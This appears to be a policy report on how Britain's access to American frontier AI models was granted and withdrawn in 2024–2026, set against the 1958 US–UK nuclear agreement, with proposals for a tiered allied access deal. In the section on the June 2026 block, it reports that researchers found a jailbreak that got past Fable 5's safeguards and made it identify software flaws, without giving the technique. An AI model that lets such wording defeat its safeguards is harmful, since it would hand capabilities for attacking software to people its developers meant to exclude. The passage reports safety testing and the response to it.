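The rule also covered weights. American companies could send controlled weights to companies in the 18 countries if the recipients stored them in secure facilities. The United States would normally have rejected applications to send them to anyone else. The controls also covered some weights produced abroad. If a British company had trained a sufficiently advanced closed model in Britain on controlled American chips, the model would have come under American export law. The 1958 agreement did not give the United States control over a British design merely because British scientists had used American equipment.

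The rule exempted published weights and would have controlled a closed model's weights only if the developer had trained the model with more computation than was needed to match the best published model. Each improvement in open-weight models would therefore have freed some closed models from control.

The United States never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Industry and allied governments had protested.

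The replacement took eighteen months. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In March the press reported a draft that would have ranked buyers by how much compute they wanted instead of by country. The government withdrew the draft before publishing it, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

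The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. It also added a licence requirement for five countries from which it thought buyers might divert chips. The main differences are these:

| Destination | January 2025 rule, never enforced | Rules since 19 November 2026 |
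|---|---|---|
| The 18 named allies and partners | No cap | No special status, and generally no licence based on destination |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Capped | Licence required, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting rules |
| Most other countries | Capped | Licence required only for countries in older restricted groups |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries | Presumption of denial | Licence required, with case-by-case review of some chips for China |

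The new rule also covers rented compute. The Bureau had held since 2009 that export controls did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of chip power.

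The threshold of 12 million units is fairly low. The 2025 Diffusion Rule's basic country cap was 790 million units, equal to 50,000 chips at 15,800 units each. At that rate, the threshold is about 760 chips, less than half of what the rule treated as a small order. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt, so officials and companies will have to judge what a customer is doing with the chips as well as count them.

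Washington now mainly ranks countries by how much it distrusts them. Britain no longer has a privileged status for chips, and it hardly needs one while most allies can buy freely. The ranking can change quickly, however, as the Bureau says it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. It also still claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau has removed the export category for weights, but the June 2026 directive showed that Washington could still restrict access to a model at short notice. The rules on models are therefore less clear than they were in January 2025.

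Another ranking may develop through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including the European Union, which joined in June after France at first objected. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, that would bar members from joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Nobody outside the department knew whether it would send the letter. If the department adopted that policy, a country's place in the ranking would depend partly on which other partnerships the country gave up.

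### What European suppliers give in return

The United States depends far more on the Dutch company ASML than it ever did on British help with warheads. ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $180 million and contains parts from some 5,000 suppliers, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German, according to War on the Rocks. CEPA's *Europe Doubles Down on Semiconductor Strengths* describes Europe's contribution to research through imec, a Belgian laboratory where TSMC tests new designs and American chipmakers take part in programmes.

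Some Europeans think their role in making chips gives them leverage. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) argues that the European Union should try to be indispensable instead of self-sufficient. American controls on lithography sales to China work only if the Dutch cooperate, and Europe could threaten to retaliate if another power cut off something Europe needed.

Casteels (2026) disagrees in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light source in every extreme ultraviolet machine, which helps Washington claim legal authority over the machines. Less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, so the company could not stop serving customers outside Europe without ruining itself. The Dutch government, not the European Union, decides on export licences, and Washington prefers to deal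 with one capital at a time. Under American pressure, the Dutch blocked exports of the most advanced machines to China in 2019 and restricted more equipment in 2023.

Casteels is more convincing about threats, since a Dutch embargo on American or Taiwanese chipmakers is hard to imagine. But Bruegel is right that the Netherlands has bargaining power, because Washington keeps asking it for more export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls before the United States imposed its own on nearly everything ASML makes. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres also want to restrict ASML's servicing of machines already in China. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) says Washington has also pushed for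 controls on ASML's suppliers, covering components from Zeiss and Trumpf and products from the chemical company BASF.

These requests are expensive. China accounted for about a third of ASML's sales in 2025, or more than €10 billion. Giambertoni considers the controls on China necessary, but warns that they reduce the revenue that funds ASML's research, on which American AI hardware also depends. She names lithography, along with testing and common standards, as one of only two areas where cooperation with Europe would probably benefit the United States however AI develops. She calls European doubts about relying on America a "legitimate response to accumulated asymmetry".

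Britain has no equivalent of ASML, although CEPA rates its chip design highly. The closest British precedent for that kind of leverage, which none of these sources mentions, is the Congo uranium ore that Britain traded for information in 1948. Britain could trade its stockpile of ore only once, whereas chipmakers need new machines and servicing from ASML every year, so the Dutch are in a stronger position in that respect.

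## How the United States has granted and refused Britain access to AI, 2024–2026

Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, but no equivalent of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Leading American companies have let AISI examine their models before release, although nothing obliges them to. Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In 2026 Washington twice cut back what Britain could see or use, once by a legal order and once by a quiet request to the companies.

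### What the two governments have agreed

In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' AI safety institutes. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. The two countries would also share basic safety research and information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Both governments promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries.

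A one-line summary on the British AI Safety Institute's website, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, adds that the two institutes agreed to "share model access". Neither institute owned a frontier model, so they could share only the access that companies had given them, presumably with the companies' permission.

The Technology Prosperity Deal of 18 September 2025 is much broader, covering nuclear energy and quantum computing as well as AI. The text, published as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, lists joint research programmes, help for researchers who need compute, and the promotion of American and British AI exports. AISI and its American counterpart, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would exchange staff and work on better ways to measure what models can do. The text does not promise either country access to any particular model.

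The deal also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement between the two countries. In December 2025 newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal because trade talks were moving slowly. The 1958 agreement has no such condition, so a dispute over tariffs or food standards would not by itself interrupt nuclear cooperation.

The third arrangement is military. Andy Burnham announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, in his first speech there as prime minister. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes it as an AI and autonomy partnership meant to help the two countries' forces work together, use AI for defence and protect critical infrastructure. In the speech, Burnham said only that the two countries were "developing" it (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

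| Arrangement | What it offers on AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum between the safety institutes, April 2024 | Joint testing, shared information, staff exchanges | A memorandum of understanding, worded mostly as intentions |
| Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Joint research, help with compute, closer work between AISI and CAISI | States that it creates no legally binding obligations |
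| AI and autonomy partnership, September 2026 | Military cooperation and protection of infrastructure | Announced while still in development |

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding, which governments generally use when they do not want to create legal duties, and its text expressly creates none. Either side can leave it by giving notice, normally of 180 days at most. The new military partnership may in time produce firmer commitments, but Burnham did not announce a treaty.

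Like the AI arrangements, the 1958 agreement does not guarantee supply, since the supplier can refuse almost any particular request. But it is a treaty that rests on an Act of Congress, with fixed rules on security, third parties and termination. The AI arrangements are more like the Modus Vivendi of 1948, under which Britain received whatever American officials chose to share.

### The block of June 2026

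On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers found them. Before the launch, AISI, the US government and several private groups spent weeks trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

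The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past the safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. American officials feared that users could reach Mythos 5's more powerful abilities this way.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees too, and Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that it also covered foreign governments and companies. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

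Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. On Monday 15 June Anthropic executives met Commerce Department officials in Washington, but the meeting ended with the restrictions still in place. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reportedly joined parts of it remotely. He was in France for the G7 summit, where several delegations raised the subject with him at the opening dinner.

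G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. If the leaders had chosen countries, access would have been tiered, with all or part of the G7 in the top tier.

By Tuesday the British request was failing. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, cited a source who had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. Officials had indicated that any relaxation of the order would more likely apply to the whole world than to particular allies. The next day Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reported that Trump had refused the request.

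Both articles rely on the Telegraph, which relied on an anonymous source, so the evidence for a formal refusal is thin. Later events support the claim, however, because the United States never announced a British exemption and the first organisations to regain access were American.

On Friday 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5. The G7 delegations had used the same phrase, but the trusted partners were now all American. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) was the first to report the letter, which covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. On the same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In *US eases ban on AI model Mythos* (2026), the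 South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and given the authorities their details.

The US government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Most British users, like most Americans, had been without it for nineteen days. Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

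### Was the danger real?

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but other researchers could check its claims by running the same tests. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic said it had at first received only a verbal account.

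Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company promised the US government, but not Britain, earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and an allocation of compute. The dispute, which had begun when foreigners lost access to a model, left American testers in a better position than before. AISI's position was unchanged on paper and soon became worse.

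The order also came during a wider dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to DW. The Pentagon had then named the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were in court. The administration described the June order as a separate matter of national security. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, undermined that claim by publicly linking the order to his own criticism of Anthropic, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

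Whichever motive mattered more, nobody in Washington seems to have accused Britain of anything. Britain's access depended on a dispute between an American company and the American government, and Starmer could offer little to settle it.

### The legal basis

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

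Bloomberg published the June letter on the 16th, and lawyers quickly found problems with it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter used that rule to restrict nearly every foreigner, including Britons. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

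A more basic question was whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since the department had not traditionally counted use over the internet as an export. In 2016 it said that being able to access a technology did not count as receiving it. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the department, wrote that the letter was so badly drafted it might not cover ordinary use of the models.

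The government's best reply would probably be that users can extract some of a model's abilities through its answers. In a technique called distillation, a rival puts a huge number of questions to the model and trains its own on the responses. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished software, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. That comparison may not last, since distillation could prove much easier. But the letter did not rest on distillation, and a concern about it would hardly justify cutting off British hospitals and banks along with Chinese laboratories.

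Members of Congress had doubts too. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice as required, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide to restore access and on what criteria. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

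The order's doubtful legal basis did little to help Britain, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite thinking it mistaken. An ally that gets its AI from a private company has to rely on that company to challenge the US government, and even a successful lawsuit may take longer than the order lasts.

### AISI and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. For the first time, AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before its release, although similar American organisations had. The Financial Times revealed this. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

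That description put the blame on the companies. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Burnham had met President Trump in New York and announced the new AI partnership two days before Politico's story.

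Anthropic seems to have agreed to the request. It had said at the launch that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to include foreign partners as soon as possible. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI, though Mythos 5.1 is the only one Stan names.

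A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and the companies were American. The first reason has some merit. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House was already worried about cybersecurity after a series of incidents.

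But this is a better argument against releasing a model widely than against letting a friendly government test it, since AISI was not going to release Mythos 5.1. The Americans may have worried that the British would leak the model, or would discover flaws in American systems first, but the official mentioned neither. Delaying the British tests also meant that fewer people looked for problems before the launch.

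The official also said that holding models back in this way had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the handling of Fable 5, which AISI helped to test in the same weeks as the US government. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the government had not applied it strictly in the spring.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request within weeks of making it, so companies could again give AISI their models before release. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which it discussed in a December 2026 publication, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The test is better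 evidence than the Telegraph's report that access resumed.

It is less clear why the White House gave way. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the decision a big win for Britain, and British officials had good reason to press for it. But the administration was also becoming more willing to oversee AI. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Because the administration wanted more testing at home, it had less reason to obstruct testing in Britain.

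### Europe's wait

The European Union is a useful comparison because it is a much larger market than Britain but has no treaty or long habit of sharing secrets with Washington. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos to study its implications for security. Banks were a particular concern because experts thought Mythos might make attacks on their systems much more effective. Two days earlier, the Irish Times had reported that the European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's technology. Both reports may be right, since the Commission could have been using one model while European security officials waited for another.

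AISI had worked on Fable 5 before its public release, so British testers were ahead of their European counterparts in the spring of 2026. But the order of 12 June applied equally to both, and Britain lost at least as much access as the EU did.

Some organisations outside the United States were also ahead of European officials in getting access. Before the June order, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos, including some that ran hospitals, power and water supplies and communications networks. They used it to scan their own computers for weaknesses. Anthropic had chosen them partly by what they needed to protect, so its choices do not give a clear ranking of countries.

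This also shows how the restrictions put British organisations at a disadvantage. When Washington limited Mythos 5 to American organisations in late June, it gave them a head start in repairing their systems. A British water company with the same software had the same flaws but could not use the tool that had found them. If the flaws are in software that both countries use, an American company can report them to the manufacturer, and the British company will eventually get the repair. Flaws in systems that the British company built for itself will stay hidden for longer.

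### Who controls British access

The companies decided to work with AISI, and Washington decided when they had to stop. The main decisions of 2026 were these:

| Date | American decision | How Washington made it | Effect on Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Block all foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order from the Commerce Department | Lost both models |
| 26 June | Allow Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions | Letter from the Commerce Department | None |
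| 30 June | Lift the export controls | Commerce Department decision | Fable 5 returned the next day |
| Reported 24 September | Keep new models from AISI until American tests are complete | Request from the National Cyber Director's office | AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release |
| Reported 11 October | Withdraw the request | Not announced publicly | Companies may again give AISI early access |

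*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) argued in July that power over new models had moved from the companies to the government. This is true of refusals. In September, Anthropic acted on a government request without a legal order. It had a strong incentive to cooperate because it had lost its newest product for nearly three weeks in June. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

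It is less accurate about permission, because Washington has not made any company give Britain a model. The October decision allows OpenAI and Anthropic to work with AISI, but the testing is voluntary and either company could stop at any time for commercial reasons. Britain therefore needs both the US government and the companies to agree, and has no binding agreement on access with either.

Britain has had privileged access in one narrow respect. AISI could test some models before the public or most foreign governments saw them, and it had enough expertise for American companies to find this worthwhile. British scientists review the work of American weapons laboratories in a similar way. The White House's request in September suggests that AISI had been receiving new models, since the request would otherwise have been pointless.

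However, Britain had no advantage over other foreign countries in using the models. The June order treated British and Russian civil servants alike. Britain's AISI had helped to examine Fable 5's safeguards for weeks, but when American officials became worried about those safeguards, they cut off the British as well.

### How far the block resembles the McMahon Act

The June order has a good deal in common with the McMahon Act of 1946, though neither Harvard Law Review nor the members of Congress compare them. Neither measure made an exception for Britain, despite recent cooperation and friendly promises. Both also cut people off from work they were taking part in. British scientists in 1946 lost access to papers they had just written, and the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to DW, the New York Times called the June order "unusually expansive" because it could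 keep employees in countries such as Britain and Canada from using the company's models.

The two restrictions differed most in how long they lasted. Congress took twelve years to reopen the sharing of weapons designs, while the Commerce Department lifted its order after eighteen days. The order also covered only two models, whereas the McMahon Act covered a whole field of knowledge. British users could switch to an older Anthropic model or to a competitor's, so the loss was mostly an inconvenience. It would have been far more serious if they had already built hospital systems or military planning around Fable 5 and nothing else could do the same work.

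Congress and the president had also switched roles since the 1950s, when Eisenhower wanted to share more with Britain and the Joint Committee held him back. In 2026 the executive imposed the restriction and members of Congress questioned it. They were mainly concerned with American companies and users rather than allies, but their questions about criteria and procedure would have helped Britain too.

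A restriction that a department can impose by letter is easier to lift than an Act of Congress, and much easier to reimpose. The McMahon Act was harsh, but ministers in London knew what it prohibited and could plan around it, as they did by building their own bomb. In 2026 they had no rule to plan around. There was no published test for counting as a trusted partner, and Britain got the answer to its request for an exemption through a newspaper.

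The cancellation of Skybolt is arguably a closer parallel, because Britain also suffered then from a decision Washington had made for its own reasons. But Macmillan went to Nassau with a promise from Eisenhower and years of joint planning behind him, and he secured Polaris. Starmer had two memoranda, neither of which promised him a model, and had to wait until Washington restored access for everyone.

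### The British debate

The June order put British reliance on American AI, previously a subject for specialists, on the front pages. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) described the lobbying as an effort to regain access. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026), in the New Statesman, asked whether the country was ready to be left out of the latest technology. Koopman wrote that overseas suppliers who could cut off access with little warning increasingly controlled critical parts of the British technology sector.

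Stan thought the refusal strengthened the case for "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that Britain would control itself, and it does up to a point. An interruption of nineteen days is a good reason to keep a second supplier and to avoid building an essential service around one model. It is a weaker reason to pay for a British frontier model, which would need a large number of American chips and so leave Britain dependent on Washington in another way. The case for a British model would be much stronger if the United States began withholding models for months at a time or using access as leverage in other disputes.

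Military AI is harder to replace at short notice. Cole and Wilkinson describe anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch", and say that some policymakers fear Britain is growing more dependent on an untrustworthy ally. They still expect Britain to keep relying on American technology. They recommend mandatory testing, more openness about how the armed forces use AI, and a larger British role in setting international rules. These measures would help commanders know whether a system is safe to use, but would not keep it running if an American supplier withdrew it. Phil Tinline discussed how Britain can keep control of its military AI in an article for Chatham House in September.

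The British government is developing the new partnership with Washington and plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. It also wants international rules for AI, which Burnham promised at the United Nations to pursue through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control the technology.

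On 24 August 2026 Burnham signed an agreement with Ukraine that made Britain the first foreign country with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. British forces can use Ukrainian battlefield data to train their own AI systems, and Ukraine gets help from British researchers and companies in return. Few other countries have such data, and the United States does not control it. The data will help Britain build drones and targeting software, but it is no substitute for a general-purpose frontier model.

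## Designs for a tiered AI agreement among allies, tested against 1958

In 2026 Britain's access to American models depended on letters and requests that Washington could reverse within weeks. Several authors have suggested more settled arrangements, but they disagree about whether allies should share defensive research, build models together or bargain for the right to buy them. Only one proposal directly discusses the allies' old arguments over nuclear sharing, and it includes a warning against dividing countries in the same way.

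### Circles of cooperation

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed three circles of countries, with the most sensitive work in the smallest.

Governments in the smallest circle would study what hostile users could do with the most advanced models and develop defences. They would train some models to cause harm in order to learn how to stop them. The circle would start with the British and American safety institutes and then expand. Zelikow and his co-authors advise against admitting the rest of the Five Eyes automatically, because that partnership grew out of wartime signals intelligence and AI defence may need different members.

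The second circle would bring together the countries that supply compute. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware outside China. China could join this group if it set up a safety institute. The widest circle would keep up scientific exchange with everyone else, through bodies such as the international panel on AI safety that Britain created.

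Zelikow and colleagues note that AI cooperation, like nuclear cooperation, began with close work between the Americans and the British. The nuclear relationship then broke down and recovered, and the hardest later questions concerned France and West Germany. Eisenhower moved towards more sharing, but Kennedy finally retreated from it. Zelikow and colleagues consider it premature and unwise to adopt atomic analogies that formally separate "haves" from "have nots", partly because the supposed "haves" have not yet settled their own principles.

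Their smallest circle would share threat research and defences, but they do not propose giving allies the weights or training methods of commercial models. This would be like keeping the 1958 agreement's joint working groups but leaving out the weapon designs. A June 2026 RAND paper, *Advancing U.S.–UK Cooperation to Secure Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also starts with the US and UK.

The plan relied on the two institutes continuing to work together, but in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute. Zelikow and his co-authors had foreseen part of this problem, writing that the habits and rules of national security work were "bound to obstruct multinational coalition work".

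### A joint project

Belfield goes much further and suggests that allies build frontier models together. The members would be the United States, Britain, some European countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with the leading AI and chip companies. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers.

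Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, which put partner countries in three tiers. The tiers differed in how much a country paid, how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft. He mentions Polaris and Trident only in passing, as other cases of an ally using an American system.

The project could run its models centrally and let people in member countries use them over the internet, or it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. Belfield compares the second method to an enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. The project would begin with a pilot and grow if it succeeded. Eventually it might have first claim on the most advanced chips.

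The United States would make the final decisions after consulting its partners. Belfield thinks allies would still have some influence because they could leave. If Washington shut them out altogether, they might combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy in a rival project. He considers this very much a second choice, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

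Belfield also ranks an allied project against a purely private one and a purely national one. The allied project comes first on five of his seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, but the one for feasibility looks sound. He expected the United States to want allies' money because a data centre for frontier training could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But private investors have so far paid much of that cost, which gives the US government less reason to share control.

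### Bargaining for access

Other authors write from the perspective of countries without a frontier model. Anton Leicht's *Cut Off*, published a month before the June 2026 restriction, predicted that access to the best models would soon become scarce and selective. Companies and governments would hold back dangerous capabilities, and companies would try to stop rivals from copying their models by training on their answers. Chips would also be scarce, and unlike ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy, an AI model needs more compute for every extra user.

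Leicht expected new models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders (mostly American companies), then to firms that had passed checks, and finally to everyone else. When Washington let Mythos 5 return in late June, the first users were American institutions, much as he had predicted.

Leicht mainly proposes that allies exchange compute for access. An ally offers an AI company a site, electricity and quick permission for a data centre, and the company promises to release its models there whenever it releases them in the United States. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said a good offer would be about a gigawatt of capacity, built in one to two years. He prefers deals with companies because the US government tends to bring other disputes into technology agreements, as it did with food standards in the Technology Prosperity Deal. A company with expensive data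 centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington on its hosts' behalf.

Forethought, a research group, gives similar advice on data centres. It also suggests that middle powers adopt American AI widely, invest in the companies that make it and support American foreign policy, so that Washington would lose more by cutting them off. It does not recommend that they build their own frontier models.

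The rest of its advice is more confrontational. Middle powers should keep China available as a credible alternative supplier and eventually be willing to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Later they might demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. They should also press for any superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to refuse to help one country crush the others. The Forethought paper concedes that a truly binding version would require the United States to permanently hand power to AI, which Americans might consider insane.

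Trading compute for access resembles the uranium bargain of 1948 more than the 1958 agreement, though neither author makes that comparison. Britain's ore gave it leverage only while the Americans were short of uranium. A host country keeps some leverage after a data centre opens, because it controls the power supply. But Britain may struggle to make an attractive offer. According to Leicht, OpenAI retreated from its part of the British buildout, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Threatening to turn to China would also be far more dangerous for Britain than for most countries, because its nuclear force needs American missiles.

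### A draft built from the 1958 terms

The draft below, including its time limits, is an illustration. No government or named author has proposed it. In it, the United States is the supplier, and each ally signs separately.

| Term | 1958 agreement | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Substantial progress in making nuclear weapons | One of the three tests compared below |
| Who decides what to share | Both governments for planning data, the supplier alone for weapon designs | Both governments for test results and early testing, the US government alone for weights and training methods, always with the company's agreement |
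| Joint working groups | Government specialists, with one technical subject per group | The same, with company staff, on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological misuse and data-centre security |
| Third-party consent | Covers classified information and later everything supplied under the agreement | Covers weights, training methods and unrepaired software flaws until equivalent information is public |
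| Supply | Case by case | General releases reach the ally on the same day and terms as American customers, and essential services may keep a copy of one model on secure local servers |
| Withdrawal | A year's notice to end the exchange of information, but none to refuse a particular item | A year's notice to end the agreement, and emergency suspensions of up to 30 days with written reasons |

Because companies own the models, an AI agreement would also need contracts with those companies. Without them, the American promise would only permit a sale that a company might never make. The draft would not force Washington to share a model, but officials would have to give reasons when they suspended access. In June, Britain received no published explanation of why an ally could not be exempted.

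Working groups would be the easiest part to set up. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that provides for five working groups under Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, which probably made it easier to sign. The US–UK nuclear working groups became valuable because their specialists met and visited each other regularly for decades, so AI groups that met only occasionally would achieve much less.

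A third-party consent clause would be harder to write. RAND finds that training insights are more difficult to protect than weights, because people can reveal them in conversation or on a visible screen. A British tester who had studied an unreleased American model would remember what she learned when she next spoke to a French colleague. The draft would have to name the protected subjects precisely enough for her to know what she could not discuss.

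The rule should cover the use of a model's answers to train a competing model, but not their ordinary use, since a British hospital could hardly ask Washington before sharing AI-written software with an Irish one. It would also need an exception for warnings, so that an ally could report a dangerous flaw it found in a third country's power grid.

The draft's supply term adopts Leicht's idea of equal access. The order that blocked Fable 5 barred only foreigners, so the term would have given Britain grounds to object. In effect, the American market lost the model too, which is why Leicht calls the block a "red herring" in this debate. The supply term would not have helped with Mythos 5, which was never on general release, so Britain would have had to seek that model under the rules for early testing.

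The withdrawal term is meant to close a gap in the 1958 agreement, which lets the United States refuse an item without ending the treaty. The gap matters more for AI, because a country that misses two or three models falls well behind. A 30-day limit would bind the Commerce Department firmly only if Congress put it into law. Legislation would take time, and a determined president might still find a way around it.

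### Three entry tests applied to three allies

The choice of entry test would largely decide who benefited. The ratings below are also original judgments, based on the evidence that follows.

| Entry test | Britain | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has built a frontier model | Arguable, because Google DeepMind is in London but has an American owner | No, though the French company Mistral makes general-purpose models | No, though it has advanced AI of its own |
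| Meets a security standard | Probably, for government testers | Probably, after negotiation | Probably, after negotiation |
| Supplies something the United States needs | Partly, through testing and research skills | Probably, through electricity for data centres | Yes, through inputs to the chip supply chain |

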